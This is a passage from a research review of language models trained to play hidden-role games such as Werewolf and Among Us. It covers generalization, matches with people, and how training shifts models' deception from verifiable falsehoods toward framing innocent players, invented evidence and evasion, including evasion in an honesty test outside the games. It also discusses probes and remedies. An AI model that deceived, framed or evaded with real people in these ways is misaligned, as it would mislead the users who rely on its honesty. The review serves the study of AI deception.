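None of these opponents is among the strongest models of late 2026. MaKTO played against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024. The more recent tests included GPT-5, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi-K2.5. In the GPT-5 test, by Zheng Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 drafted the speeches for both sides and the trained Refiner rewrote those of one side, so GPT-5 did not face a separately trained team. Zhang and colleagues also used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, but only to label and score the games.

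Public tournaments show how general models compare with one another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, run Game Arena, where AI models compete at games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, February 2, 2026) announced the addition of Werewolf and poker. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on the Werewolf leaderboard dated January 22. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the rankings come from many matches between every pair of models, and the game software is open source.

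Kelly credits the two models with noticing when a player's votes contradicted that player's public claims, and with using these contradictions to build agreement among teammates. The training studies try to teach these skills, among others, but general models had acquired them without training aimed at Werewolf. The ranking is old for this field, since it leaves out every model released after January.

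In a smaller tournament, described in Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, seven models each played ten matches against each of the others. Each model has separate ratings as werewolf and as villager. He and colleagues' results suggest this is sensible, because skill on one side can improve without skill on the other. Ten matches are too few to compare two particular models, though, because the win rate between equal players would have a standard error of 16 percentage points.

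None of the training studies has entered its player in a tournament like these, so nobody knows whether a small model trained on Werewolf can beat the best general models at it.

### New games

He and colleagues kept three hidden-role games out of training: Spyfall, Chameleon and The Resistance. The table gives win rates against Gemma over 360 of these games:

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After GRPO |
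|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 40% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 48% | 56% |

Imitation barely helped the two larger models here, though it had raised their win rates on the training games by 19 to 23 points. The play they copied from the winners was apparently specific to those games. Reinforcement learning helped all three models, but much less than on the training games, where it added 21 to 32 points.

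Without special training, GPT-4o won 58 percent of the new games and GPT-5-mini won 56 percent. Qwen3-4B easily beat both models on the games it was trained on, but only came close to them on new ones.

The 54 percent is also favorable because He and colleagues chose the version of the model that did best on the new games. A second run of the same recipe won 51 percent of the new games after 60 updates but only 38 percent after 180, slightly less than the imitation model. The researchers evaluated the ten lighter runs at a fixed point, where they won between 41 and 51 percent, with a mean of 46. Someone who trains this model once, without testing on the new games along the way, should expect a gain of about 6 points rather than 15. Runs with the same deals and starting weights varied as much as the others, so much of the variation came from the model's random choice of words.

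This also weakens the case for training a single seat. The best single-seat version won 54 percent of the new games, whole-team training won about 47 percent, and self-play had reached 43 percent after 40 updates. But the lighter single-seat runs also won about 47 percent. Frozen teammates may help a model play unfamiliar games by preventing private conventions, but the evidence for this is one run at its best point.

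When both the game and the opponent were new, the win rate rose from 32 to 37.5 percent. On the training games, it rose from 46 to 57 percent against the same new opponent.

### When training goes on too long

Between updates 180 and 240, Qwen3-4B improved from 81 to 86 percent on the training games but fell from 54 to 45 percent on the new ones. He et al. call this ordinary overfitting.

The fall amounts to 35 fewer wins in 360 games. Spies in The Resistance dropped from 52 wins in 60 games to 27, and Chameleons dropped from 58 to 40. These two hidden roles won 43 fewer games in total, so the other roles combined must have won 8 more.

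The spies often made the simple mistake of letting missions succeed. On missions, the untrained model played a fail card 82 percent of the time, the imitation model 64 percent, the model at 180 updates 98 percent, and the model at 240 updates 60 percent. Some of the earlier gain on new games may therefore have come from playing an obvious card rather than from better social skill. The imitation model and the model at 240 updates played the card about equally often. If their spies also won about equally often, the spy role alone would explain nearly half of the improvement from 40 to 54 percent.

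The Chameleons deteriorated more strangely. After 180 updates, caught Chameleons still won by naming the secret word 92 percent of the time, but after 240 updates this fell to 37 percent. In one deal, the earlier version correctly guessed "rabbit", while the later version said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", its own clue.

Speech in the training games became more formulaic over the same period. The share of speeches that reused a template from another deal, with only the names changed, doubled from 9 percent after imitation to 18 percent. In the new games it stayed below 2 percent, so stock phrases did not directly cause the losses there. The model seems instead to have been losing its general ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. In the new games, the share of actions that the game engine could not read rose from 0.6 percent after imitation to 5.9 percent at 180 updates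 and 8.7 percent at 240, compared with 1.7 percent in the training games at 240 updates.

A trainer can avoid most of this by testing on new games during training and stopping at the best point. An independent test then requires a third set of games, because the second was used to select the model. He and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such set.

### Small changes to Werewolf

Even changing one role can remove much of a trained player's advantage. Ye and colleagues trained MaKTO on Werewolf with a Guard, then tested it with a Hunter in the Guard's place. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's win rates in head-to-head games:

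| Opponent | With a Guard (trained) | With a Hunter (new) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned 72B model, before KTO | 58% | 52% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that MaKTO generalizes strongly, since it still had the highest average win rate, at 56.3 percent. But GPT-4o averaged 56.0 percent and won slightly more than half of its direct games against MaKTO. If each figure comes from 100 games, as in the original setting, the 19-point fall in MaKTO's win rate against GPT-4o is larger than chance would usually produce. MaKTO's win rate against the model it started from also fell, from 8 points above even to 2, which is too small a lead to distinguish from none.

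Xu and colleagues trained their selection network on seven-player games and tested it with six and eight players. It raised the village's win rate from 18 to 23 percent with six players and from 27 to 30 percent with eight. Each figure has an uncertainty of 4 to 6 points, so neither gain is reliable by itself. The evidence that the network works with other language models is stronger. Besides helping GPT-4, it raised the win rate of LLaMA-7B from 14 to 19 percent and that of ChatGLM-6B from 11 to 21 percent.

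### Other kinds of game and conversation

He and colleagues also entered their models in a tournament of 17 competitive social games against nine other models. Besides hidden-role games, including the ones used in training, it had bargaining, bluffing, social strategy and games of simultaneous choice. They rated the players with Elo, the system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated d points above another should score

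1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 42 points corresponds to winning 56 percent of the time.

| Model | Elo after imitation | Elo after GRPO | Gain in hidden-role games alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 976 | 1056 | 122 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1017 | 1060 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1052 | 1091 | 62 |

GPT-4o was rated 1066 and GPT-5-mini 1122, so the smallest model nearly caught up with GPT-4o, but most of the gains came from hidden-role games. The 1.7B and 32B models also improved at bargaining. None of the three changed significantly at bluffing, social strategy or simultaneous choice. The bluffing result is slightly surprising, since the hidden side has to bluff all the time in the training games, but it fits with the hidden side's failure to improve against Qwen3.8.

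Sotopia tests social skill outside games. Two characters with private goals hold a conversation, such as a negotiation, and a language model scores how well each one does. Zheng Zhang and colleagues used it to test the method from *The Stackelberg Speaker*. The table shows how well the character achieved its goal, scored from 0 to 10, without and with the Refiner. MetaMind is a prompting system designed for social reasoning.

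| Agent | All 450 test tasks | The 90 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8.43 → 8.58 | 7.06 → 7.12 |
| MetaMind | 8.70 → 8.92 | 7.16 → 7.59 |

The researchers say that their framework transfers to open-ended conversation. They trained a separate Refiner for this test on 3,000 examples from Sotopia's own training scenarios, so the results show that the training method also works on ordinary conversations. They don't show that training a model on Werewolf makes it better at negotiating. The gains are small, and Gemini-2.5-Flash both wrote the drafts and judged the conversations. A judge may favor longer or more elaborate speeches, which the Refiner tends to produce.

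He and colleagues applied Sotopia's scoring system to the hidden-role games. Reinforcement learning raised goal scores by 0.4 to 0.8 points but lowered believability, which measures how natural and in character a player seems, by 0.8 to 1.6 points, mainly because players copied one another. In the main run, players whom the judge criticized for repeating others averaged 5.2 for believability, compared with 6.7 for the rest. Believability recovered after 240 updates, when copying became less common, but by then the model was playing new games worse.

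### Matches with people

In three of the training studies, the trained agents played games with people. The studies differ in how experienced the people were and how many of them played in each game.

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 adults who were fluent in English and paid them $10 an hour. Twenty of them each played ten seven-player games with six copies of the trained agent. The other 140 formed 20 groups of seven, and each group played 30 games. In ten of these the trained agent replaced one person, in ten a prompted agent did, and in ten all seven players were people. Everyone knew which players were AI. The table shows how often the player in the seventh seat won, over 100 games per figure:

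| Player in the seventh seat | With six trained agents: villager / werewolf | With six people: villager / werewolf |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent | 25% / 61% | 29% / 54% |
| Trained agent | 30% / 70% | 36% / 67% |
| Person | 28% / 67% | 38% / 66% |

The trained agent did about as well as a person in both settings. Xu and colleagues call this human-level play, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. The six other players largely determine the result, and the figures from games with six people have uncertainties of 5 to 8 points. Even the prompted agent, which was clearly weaker in games between AI players, had a win rate only 9 points below a person's when playing as a villager among people. The recruits did not need experience with Werewolf, so "human-level" here means the level of an ordinary player.

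In games with people, the trained agent led the prompted one by 7 points as a villager and 13 as a werewolf. Neither lead is much larger than its uncertainty, but both are at least as large as the leads in games with AI players, so there is no sign that the benefit of training disappears among people.

Ye and colleagues tested MaKTO against much stronger opponents, 14 people who had each played more than 1,000 games. MaKTO filled every seat on one side and people filled the other. It won five of ten games as the village and seven of ten as the werewolves, or 60 percent overall. With only 20 games, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so MaKTO could be somewhat weaker than these players or much stronger. It is very unlikely to be far weaker, which is impressive for a model that can't draw on years of play with the same community.

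They also ran 30 mixed games, each with two to seven people and a random selection of AI players. MaKTO won 61.8 percent of its appearances, with an uncertainty of 8.3 points, and finished fourth among all the players. The people averaged 54 percent. MaKTO's figures are consistent with 21 wins in 34 appearances and a standard error of 8.3 points, so its lead of about 8 points over the average person is less than one standard error. The games are still useful for checking whether MaKTO depends on private conventions, because it often had human teammates.

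In the matches run by Zheng Zhang and colleagues, sixteen volunteers played five games each, always as the only person among six AI players. Ten had played Werewolf before, four knew only the rules, and two were new to the game.

| Player | Win rate | Votes received per game | Votes received from people per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40.0% | 2.06 | |
| ReAct | 20.7% | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| ReAct with the Refiner | 28.8% | 2.34 | 1.08 |
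| LSPO | 41.3% | 1.83 | 0.54 |
| LSPO with the Refiner | 44.1% | 1.58 | 0.39 |

The Refiner raised ReAct's win rate by 8 points and LSPO's by 3. If the six kinds of agent appeared equally often, each played about 80 times, and the standard errors of these gains are about 7 and 8 points, so both gains could be due to chance. The difference between the best agent and the volunteers could also easily be due to chance.

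Votes from people are the most relevant measure, because most of the listeners were AI models. Agents with the Refiner received fewer of these votes, which suggests that the rewritten speeches also seemed less suspicious to people. The figures are hard to believe, though. The average across all six kinds of agent is about 0.9 votes per game. At that rate, six agents would receive more than five votes from a single person in every game, but a seven-player game rarely has more than three rounds of voting. The researchers must have counted in some other way, so the ranking of the agents is more trustworthy than the numbers.

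### Could players tell the model from a person?

In both kinds of match, Ye and colleagues asked every human player to label each of the other players as human or AI. The table shows how often people correctly labeled each model as AI:

| Model | Labeled as AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.6% |
| Agent modeled on the Thinker | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuned 72B model, before KTO | 53.0% |
| MaKTO | 48.9% |

Ye and colleagues say that MaKTO passes this version of the Turing test because players labeled it as AI 48.9 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. That comparison is right only if players also label real people as AI about half the time. If they mislabeled only 20 percent of real people, for example, the model would stand out clearly. The study does not report how often players mislabeled real people.

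Imitating expert players accounts for nearly all of the difference between GPT-4o and MaKTO, and KTO changed the result by only 4 points. The expert data included experienced players' slang, such as "Goldwater" for someone whom the Seer has cleared, and GPT-4o had no such training. A model can therefore become more convincing as a person without playing much better. The models of He and colleagues improved at the game but seemed less natural.

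### Ratings of complete games

Lingzhe Zhang and colleagues did not have people play against their model. Instead, raters read transcripts of complete nine-player games and scored the village from 1 to 5. The raters didn't know whether the village was trained. They could see everyone's roles, the night actions and the villagers' private notes about their beliefs and intentions. Each version of the model received 89 ratings, or 178 in all:

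| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading of other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |

The study describes these as ratings from "invited human participants", but other passages suggest that a language model produced most of them. It calls 74 matched pairs of games the "scalable" evaluation. It then repeats the analysis without games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves, in case overlap between that opponent and the "scalable evaluator" affected the results. The methods section describes this as overlap with the "evaluator model family", a term that would not apply to a human rater. If a model rated all 74 pairs, it supplied 148 of the 178 ratings, which leaves at most 30 from people, 15 for each version. The study does not report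 the two groups separately, so the scores are not good evidence of what people think.

The ratings still have some value, though they come mostly from a model. The trained village received the higher overall score in 42 of the 74 pairs, the same score in 25 and a lower one in 7. Leaving out the Qwen3.7-Plus games, in which the evaluator may have judged werewolves from its own model family, did not change the difference of 1.09 points. This check does not rule out a general preference by the evaluator for the trained model's style.

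The raters could also see who won. Their instructions told them not to give a high score just for winning, but it is hard to judge a strategy without being influenced by its result, and the trained village presumably won far more often. Human-like play, the quality that depends least on the result, improved the least, and in the matched pairs the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.067). The researchers noticed that trained players still repeated accusations, changed their suspicions abruptly and spoke mechanically. Even after training, every average rating was below the middle of the scale.

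## Lying and false accusation by trained players

The hidden side can hardly win these games without misleading the other players, so a trained werewolf that lies is playing the game as designed. It is less obvious which kinds of deception training encourages, whether the majority side also learns to lie, and whether trained agents also deceive outside the game.

### Kinds of deception

| Kind | What the speaker does | Example |
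|---|---|---|
| Known falsehood | States something it knows to be untrue | A Werewolf says it is the Seer |
| Framing | Accuses a player it knows to be innocent | An imposter says it suspects a crewmate |
| Concealment | Leaves out something relevant | An imposter says which room it was in but not that it killed someone there |
| Invented evidence | Reports something it did not observe | A crewmate claims to have seen a murder |

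Some studies add equivocation, meaning vague or evasive answers. These kinds of deception also overlap. For example, an imposter who claims to have seen Green kill someone states a falsehood, invents evidence and frames Green at once. Invented evidence can also support a true conclusion, as when a crewmate who rightly suspects Green pretends to have seen the murder.

The same words can be deceptive from one player and honest from another. In a game of Chameleon logged by He and colleagues, a Citizen named Laura gave the clue "south" when other players had given clues like "wool" and "soft". Donald, another Citizen, called her clue "a huge outlier" and accused her. Jeffrey, the Chameleon, repeated Donald's accusation almost word for word, and the players voted Laura out. Donald was mistaken, but Jeffrey was framing Laura, because he knew that he himself was the only Chameleon.

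### How researchers label a lie

To lie, a speaker has to believe that what it says is false, and a transcript doesn't show what a language model believes. Researchers usually infer a player's beliefs from the private information the game gave it. For example, a Werewolf's prompt names its partner, so the Werewolf should know that everyone else is innocent.

He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each game with all the roles and private information, but without the result or the version of the model that was playing. Claude could give a speech any of twelve labels and had to quote the words that justified each one. The researchers dropped 68 of the 19,798 labels because their quotes did not appear in the speech. They then read 40 labels themselves and agreed with all 16 that marked framing or white lies, such as feigned agreement. The counts they give suggest that none of the 40 marked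 a known falsehood, so the labels for known falsehoods are less well tested. The check also couldn't show how many deceptive speeches Claude had missed.

This method assumes that a player remembers the information it received in the game. Small models often lose track of this information, and a confused player's false statement looks the same as a lie.

Some researchers label deception by asking the speaker whether it was being deceptive, and others have a second model classify what it said. Mirakhor asks players for their beliefs at fixed points during Among Us meetings, in a benchmark of more than 8,700 games with 21 model families. Comparing a player's stated belief with its public message comes closest to the definition of a lie, although the stated belief may be unreliable.

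### Models with no training in the games

Language models deceive in these games without special training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of *Among Us* to study deception that arises from a player's goals. The prompts include the rules and each player's objective but no instruction to lie. They tested 18 models and gave each a "Deception Elo", a rating of its ability to deceive. In their post introducing the work, they suggest that the strongest models win more because they are better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. The rating compares models but doesn't measure what share of their statements are false.

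In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that share by asking players to judge their own honesty after every statement. Each game had four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor.

| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% |

The study's figures conflict, so none of them is a reliable estimate of how often werewolves lie. These 324 statements supposedly come from 100 games, but the abstract reports 7,320 statements and says that werewolves were deceptive in 31 percent of turns. A third count covers 710 statements, 40 percent of them deceptive.

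The Villagers' 71 percent shows a deeper problem with self-reports. Villagers have little reason to lie, but these ones counted hedging and withholding information as deception. Among the deceptive statements in the count of 710, 45 percent were omissions and only 10 percent were outright fabrications. Agarwal and colleagues report that the other players flagged 40 percent of fabrications, 57.5 percent of omissions, and 51 percent of the statements that speakers called truthful. These figures contradict their claim that players caught fabrications more reliably than subtler deception.

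The results for the majority side look very different under a stricter definition of lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) took meeting statements by seven models from the sandbox of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso. A judge model that was told what each speaker knew checked every statement twice for false assertions. Crewmates lied so rarely that the researchers had to manufacture examples by replaying situations with an added instruction to state a particular falsehood. All 1,616 crewmate lies in the data set came from these replays.

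Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found that outright lies were rare even among deceptive statements. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 controlled every player, and had Google's Gemini model classify what the players said. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini agreed with human coders 86 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent agreement between two human coders.

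| Type | Share of deceptive utterances |
|---|---|
| Equivocation | 91.2% |
| Falsification | 2.2% |
| Concealment | 0.7% |
| Missing or unclassifiable | 6.0% |

Llama may have told few lies partly because it made few factual claims. By the same study's count, about 98 percent of utterances were directives, such as proposals about what the group should do next. Statements of fact made up only 1.7 percent of what impostors said and 0.5 percent of what crewmates said. (These labels are shaky, since three runs of the classifier agreed on only 41 percent of utterances.)

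Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and they interpret this as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections usually have more meetings, so players have more chances to speak. No type of deception predicted which side won.

Models also differ in how they deceive. In *Triadic Werewolf*, which used self-reports like those in *WOLF*, GPT-4.1 never reported fabricating anything, while DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled about 62 percent of its statements as fabrication when it played the Jester. The paper concludes that the style of deception depends more on the model than on the role. This is mostly convincing, although GPT-4.1 favored different types of deception as the Jester and as a Werewolf.

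### Why crewmates invent evidence

Untrained crewmates rarely lie, but the crewmates trained by Sarkar and colleagues often made up evidence against the real imposter. In one sample discussion, after Yellow has found Purple's body, Green says "I don't know", and then Red, the imposter, accuses Green. Green replies that Red killed Blue in a different room. Blue is alive and speaks next, but the players vote Red out anyway.

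The reward for changing beliefs helps explain this. It depends only on how far a message moves the crewmates' belief in the true imposter, so a false message earns as much as a true one with the same effect, and a false message can have a larger effect.

Suppose a crewmate suspects Green and has a 70 percent chance of being right, while each listener suspects Green and two other players equally. An honest hint raises a listener's suspicion of Green by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.05 for each of the other two. A false claim to have seen Green kill someone shifts these suspicions four times as much.

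| Message | If Green is the imposter (70%) | If not (30%) | Average reward per listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hint | +0.10 | −0.05 | 0.055 |
| Invented eyewitness report | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0.22 |

The invented report earns four times as much on average. It would lose reward only if the hunch were right less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. The reward therefore discourages accusing the wrong player, but it does not discourage supporting a correct accusation with false evidence.

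Listeners that keep learning should eventually discount such reports, because the listening loss trains them to trust a claim according to how often similar claims are true. "I saw Green do it" would then carry little more weight than "I suspect Green", and a crewmate who really had seen a murder would have more trouble convincing the others. The frozen crewmate in Sarkar and colleagues' training never learns this, so false evidence can keep persuading it.

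The crewmates may not have been lying in the ordinary sense. Sarkar and colleagues say that small models may be bad at recalling what they saw, and a player who names a living crewmate as the victim does seem confused. The researchers don't report how often crewmates invented evidence, either with or without the speaking reward. The reward explains why training would tolerate or reinforce the behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward caused it.

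Trained imposters, whose reward is the opposite of the crewmates', made counter-accusations by copying the way crewmates talked. In another sample, the imposter Pink names Orange as the likely imposter, the players eject Orange by two votes to one, and Pink wins. Untrained imposters also did this to a lesser extent when they played against strong crewmates, probably by imitating the messages they had just read, so training strengthened an existing tendency.

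Rewards for winning, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used in their six-game experiment, also usually don't depend on whether players tell the truth. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* bases its payoffs on winning, survival and votes, with 300 points for a win and a 10-point penalty for being eliminated. A Werewolf that tells the truth about its role will usually lose points for all three.

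### From false statements to false accusations

He and colleagues provide the best measurements of how deception changes during training, because they labeled the same model at four stages on the same deals. Their reward also had no term for truth. The table gives shares of the hidden side's speeches:

| Label | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames a player it knows to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
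| States a known falsehood (without Undercover) | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Tells a white lie | 7% | 10% | 6% | 3% |

He et al. conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the hidden side deceives rather than how much. The three rates add up to between 44 and 50 percent at every stage, which is consistent with this conclusion, but the sum is only a rough check because one speech can have several labels.

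The likely reason is that false accusations are safer than false statements of fact. If a Werewolf lies about how it voted, anyone can check the record. If it says another player seems suspicious, nobody can prove it wrong until that player's role is revealed, and the player may already have been eliminated by then. The hidden side also needs the group to vote for someone else, and false accusations directly encourage that.

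Copying opponents' speeches doesn't explain the rise in framing, although a hidden player does frame someone by repeating a villager's mistaken accusation. Near-copies rose from 2 percent of the hidden side's speeches after imitation training to 45 percent at 120 updates, but fell to 3 percent by 240 updates, when framing was at its highest.

The fall in known falsehoods is less certain. More than half of it came from imitation, before reinforcement learning began. The figures also leave out Undercover, where hidden players pretend to have the Civilians' word. After 180 updates, hidden players did this in half their speeches in that game, so including Undercover could shrink or reverse the fall. The deception labels all come from one training run. The ten lighter runs confirmed changes that a program could count, such as votes and copying, but He and colleagues do not report such labels for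 them.

The new style of deception was also of limited use, since the hidden side's improvement did not carry over to an unfamiliar opponent.

### What OMAR's comparison can show

Jiang and colleagues also report figures for deception by trained werewolves:

| Behavior | Werewolves that survived | Werewolves that were eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing their identity | 59% | 35% |
| Manipulating votes | 43% | 26% |
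| Supporting one another | 41% | 32% |

Jiang and colleagues write that the trained model "increasingly demonstrates" concealment, but they give no figures for the model before training. Both columns describe the trained model, so the comparison shows that concealment and survival went together but not that training increased either.

It doesn't show that concealment helped werewolves survive, either. A werewolf that the Seer has exposed can no longer hide its identity convincingly and will probably be voted out, whatever it has learned. Surviving werewolves also speak in more rounds, so they have more chances to do all three things.

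### A test outside the games

*AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models tell the truth when doing so conflicts with their goal. In one scenario, a model represents a public health department and has to win support for a flu shot that it knows to be ineffective and sometimes harmful. A simulated member of the public then asks about side effects.

A judge model labels each conversation truthful if the tested model reveals all the relevant information, a partial lie if it conceals or equivocates, and a falsification if it asserts something untrue. In the original study, GPT-4o was the judge and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 85 percent of the time. All six models that Su and colleagues tested were truthful in fewer than half of their conversations.

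He and colleagues ran 290 of these conversations with each version of Qwen3-4B:

| Behavior | Untrained | After imitation | 180 updates | 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Partial lie | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Falsification | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

They used GPT-6-Luna as both the simulated person and the judge, so these figures cannot be compared with those of Su and colleagues.

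Falsification halved overall, and imitation and reinforcement learning each account for about half of the drop. Imitation made the model more truthful. When asked about a faulty product, the untrained model said confidently that there were no known issues, while the imitation model might mention a known problem with the zipper. Reinforcement learning mostly replaced falsifications with partial lies and did not significantly change the share of truthful conversations.

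The 31 percent comes from the model at 240 updates, which had already become worse at unfamiliar games. At 180 updates, the version He and colleagues use for their main results, falsification was only 6.5 points lower than after imitation, a drop close to what chance could produce. The rise in partial lies was already clear at 180 updates.

Some of that rise may come from silent turns rather than learned deception. After reinforcement learning, the model took no action on about 4 percent of its turns, compared with 0.1 percent before. If it had ten turns per conversation, about a third of conversations would contain at least one silence, which a judge could easily interpret as evasion. To test whether hidden-role games in particular caused the rise, researchers would have to train the same model for as long on a game that doesn't reward deception, then repeat the test.

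### Role-play or a learned habit?

One interpretation is that trained players are only playing a part. The rules give them a role that requires deception, and everyone at the table knows that somebody is lying. There is good evidence for this:

- Untrained crewmates rarely lie in the same games in which impostors deceive, so the behavior depends on the role.
- In He and colleagues' experiment, the hidden side's deception changed form without clearly becoming more common.
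- Falsification outside the games fell, when a general habit of lying should have raised it.

The other interpretation is that training teaches the model a way of misleading people that it then uses elsewhere. The main evidence is that the model changed in the same way in both settings, moving from refutable claims to accusations that nobody could refute in the games, and from false statements to evasion in AI-LieDar. Sarkar and colleagues' crewmates also fit this interpretation better, because their role did not require them to deceive anyone.

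AI-LieDar can't show whether models lie only because they see deception as acceptable role-play, since, like Werewolf, it gives the model a role and a reason to hide something. A model trained on Werewolf might treat a salesperson's instructions as another such game. But Su and colleagues found that other models still lied sometimes when instructed that honesty was the top priority, so permission to play a role can't account for all such lies.

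In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an experiment without hidden roles, agents competed for a client's contract and then rewrote their own instructions. In single-turn bids where the prompt did not mention deception, every model already told at least one falsehood in 84 percent or more of sessions. When the rules allowed deception, one round of rewriting raised the Qwen agent's win rate from 12 to 56 percent, and its bids became more deceptive. Deceptive strategies also worked better than honest ones on unfamiliar tasks. This is only indirect evidence about trained players, because the agents changed their prompts and not their weights.

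The evidence supports a narrow version of the habit interpretation. Training on these games may change how a model misleads people elsewhere, but there is no good evidence that it makes the model more willing to mislead them. The model trained by He and colleagues practiced both sides. A better test would train one copy of a model only as a villager and another only as a werewolf, then test both on AI-LieDar. If only the werewolf copy became more evasive, practice at deception would be the likely cause.

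### Possible remedies

**Penalizing falsehoods** is the most direct remedy. Sarkar and colleagues call optimizing for truthfulness an important direction for future work. Their game would suit this because its engine records where everyone was and what they could see, so a program could check many of the players' claims.

No published training run appears to penalize known falsehoods in a hidden-role game. The closest is the GPT-4o fact check that Ye and colleagues used to label Werewolf speeches. It discourages lies that contradict public facts, but a false claim to be the Seer can agree with all of those facts and still earn a good label. Jiang and colleagues' GPT-5 filter did not check for truth.

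A penalty limited to checkable falsehoods could make deception harder to spot, because players could switch to framing and evasion. The model from He and colleagues switched to them without any such penalty. Penalizing framing too would be easy, since the game engine records which players are innocent and which speakers know it. But a Werewolf that can't accuse villagers has little chance of winning. It would make more sense to apply the penalty only to the majority side, which can win honestly, and to measure how many more games that side loses as a result.

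**Detecting deception inside the model** would not require changing the reward. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, on factual questions that began with an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. These probes also worked very well on Among Us.

A probe might recognize the impostor's role instead of the lie. The data in *Telling FIBS* help to separate the two because they include honest statements by impostors and lies by crewmates, and a good probe should flag only the lies. But the crewmates lied under instruction, and the model may represent spontaneous lies differently. The players in both data sets were also general models, so the probes still need testing on players trained to win.

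**Rules for the research itself** are a third possibility. The European Union's AI Act restricts the use of deceptive AI systems but exempts research on them. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) propose four risk levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A project's level depends on its worst score for features such as severity, reversibility and the number of people it could affect, regardless of what the researchers intend. From the third level up, researchers who build a deceptive ability would also have to develop ways to detect and limit it.

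Most experiments with hidden-role games would probably fall into the second level, which covers extended deception in a bounded or consented setting. Experiments at that level are supposed to have access controls and isolated repositories, but Sarkar and colleagues released their code and trained models publicly.
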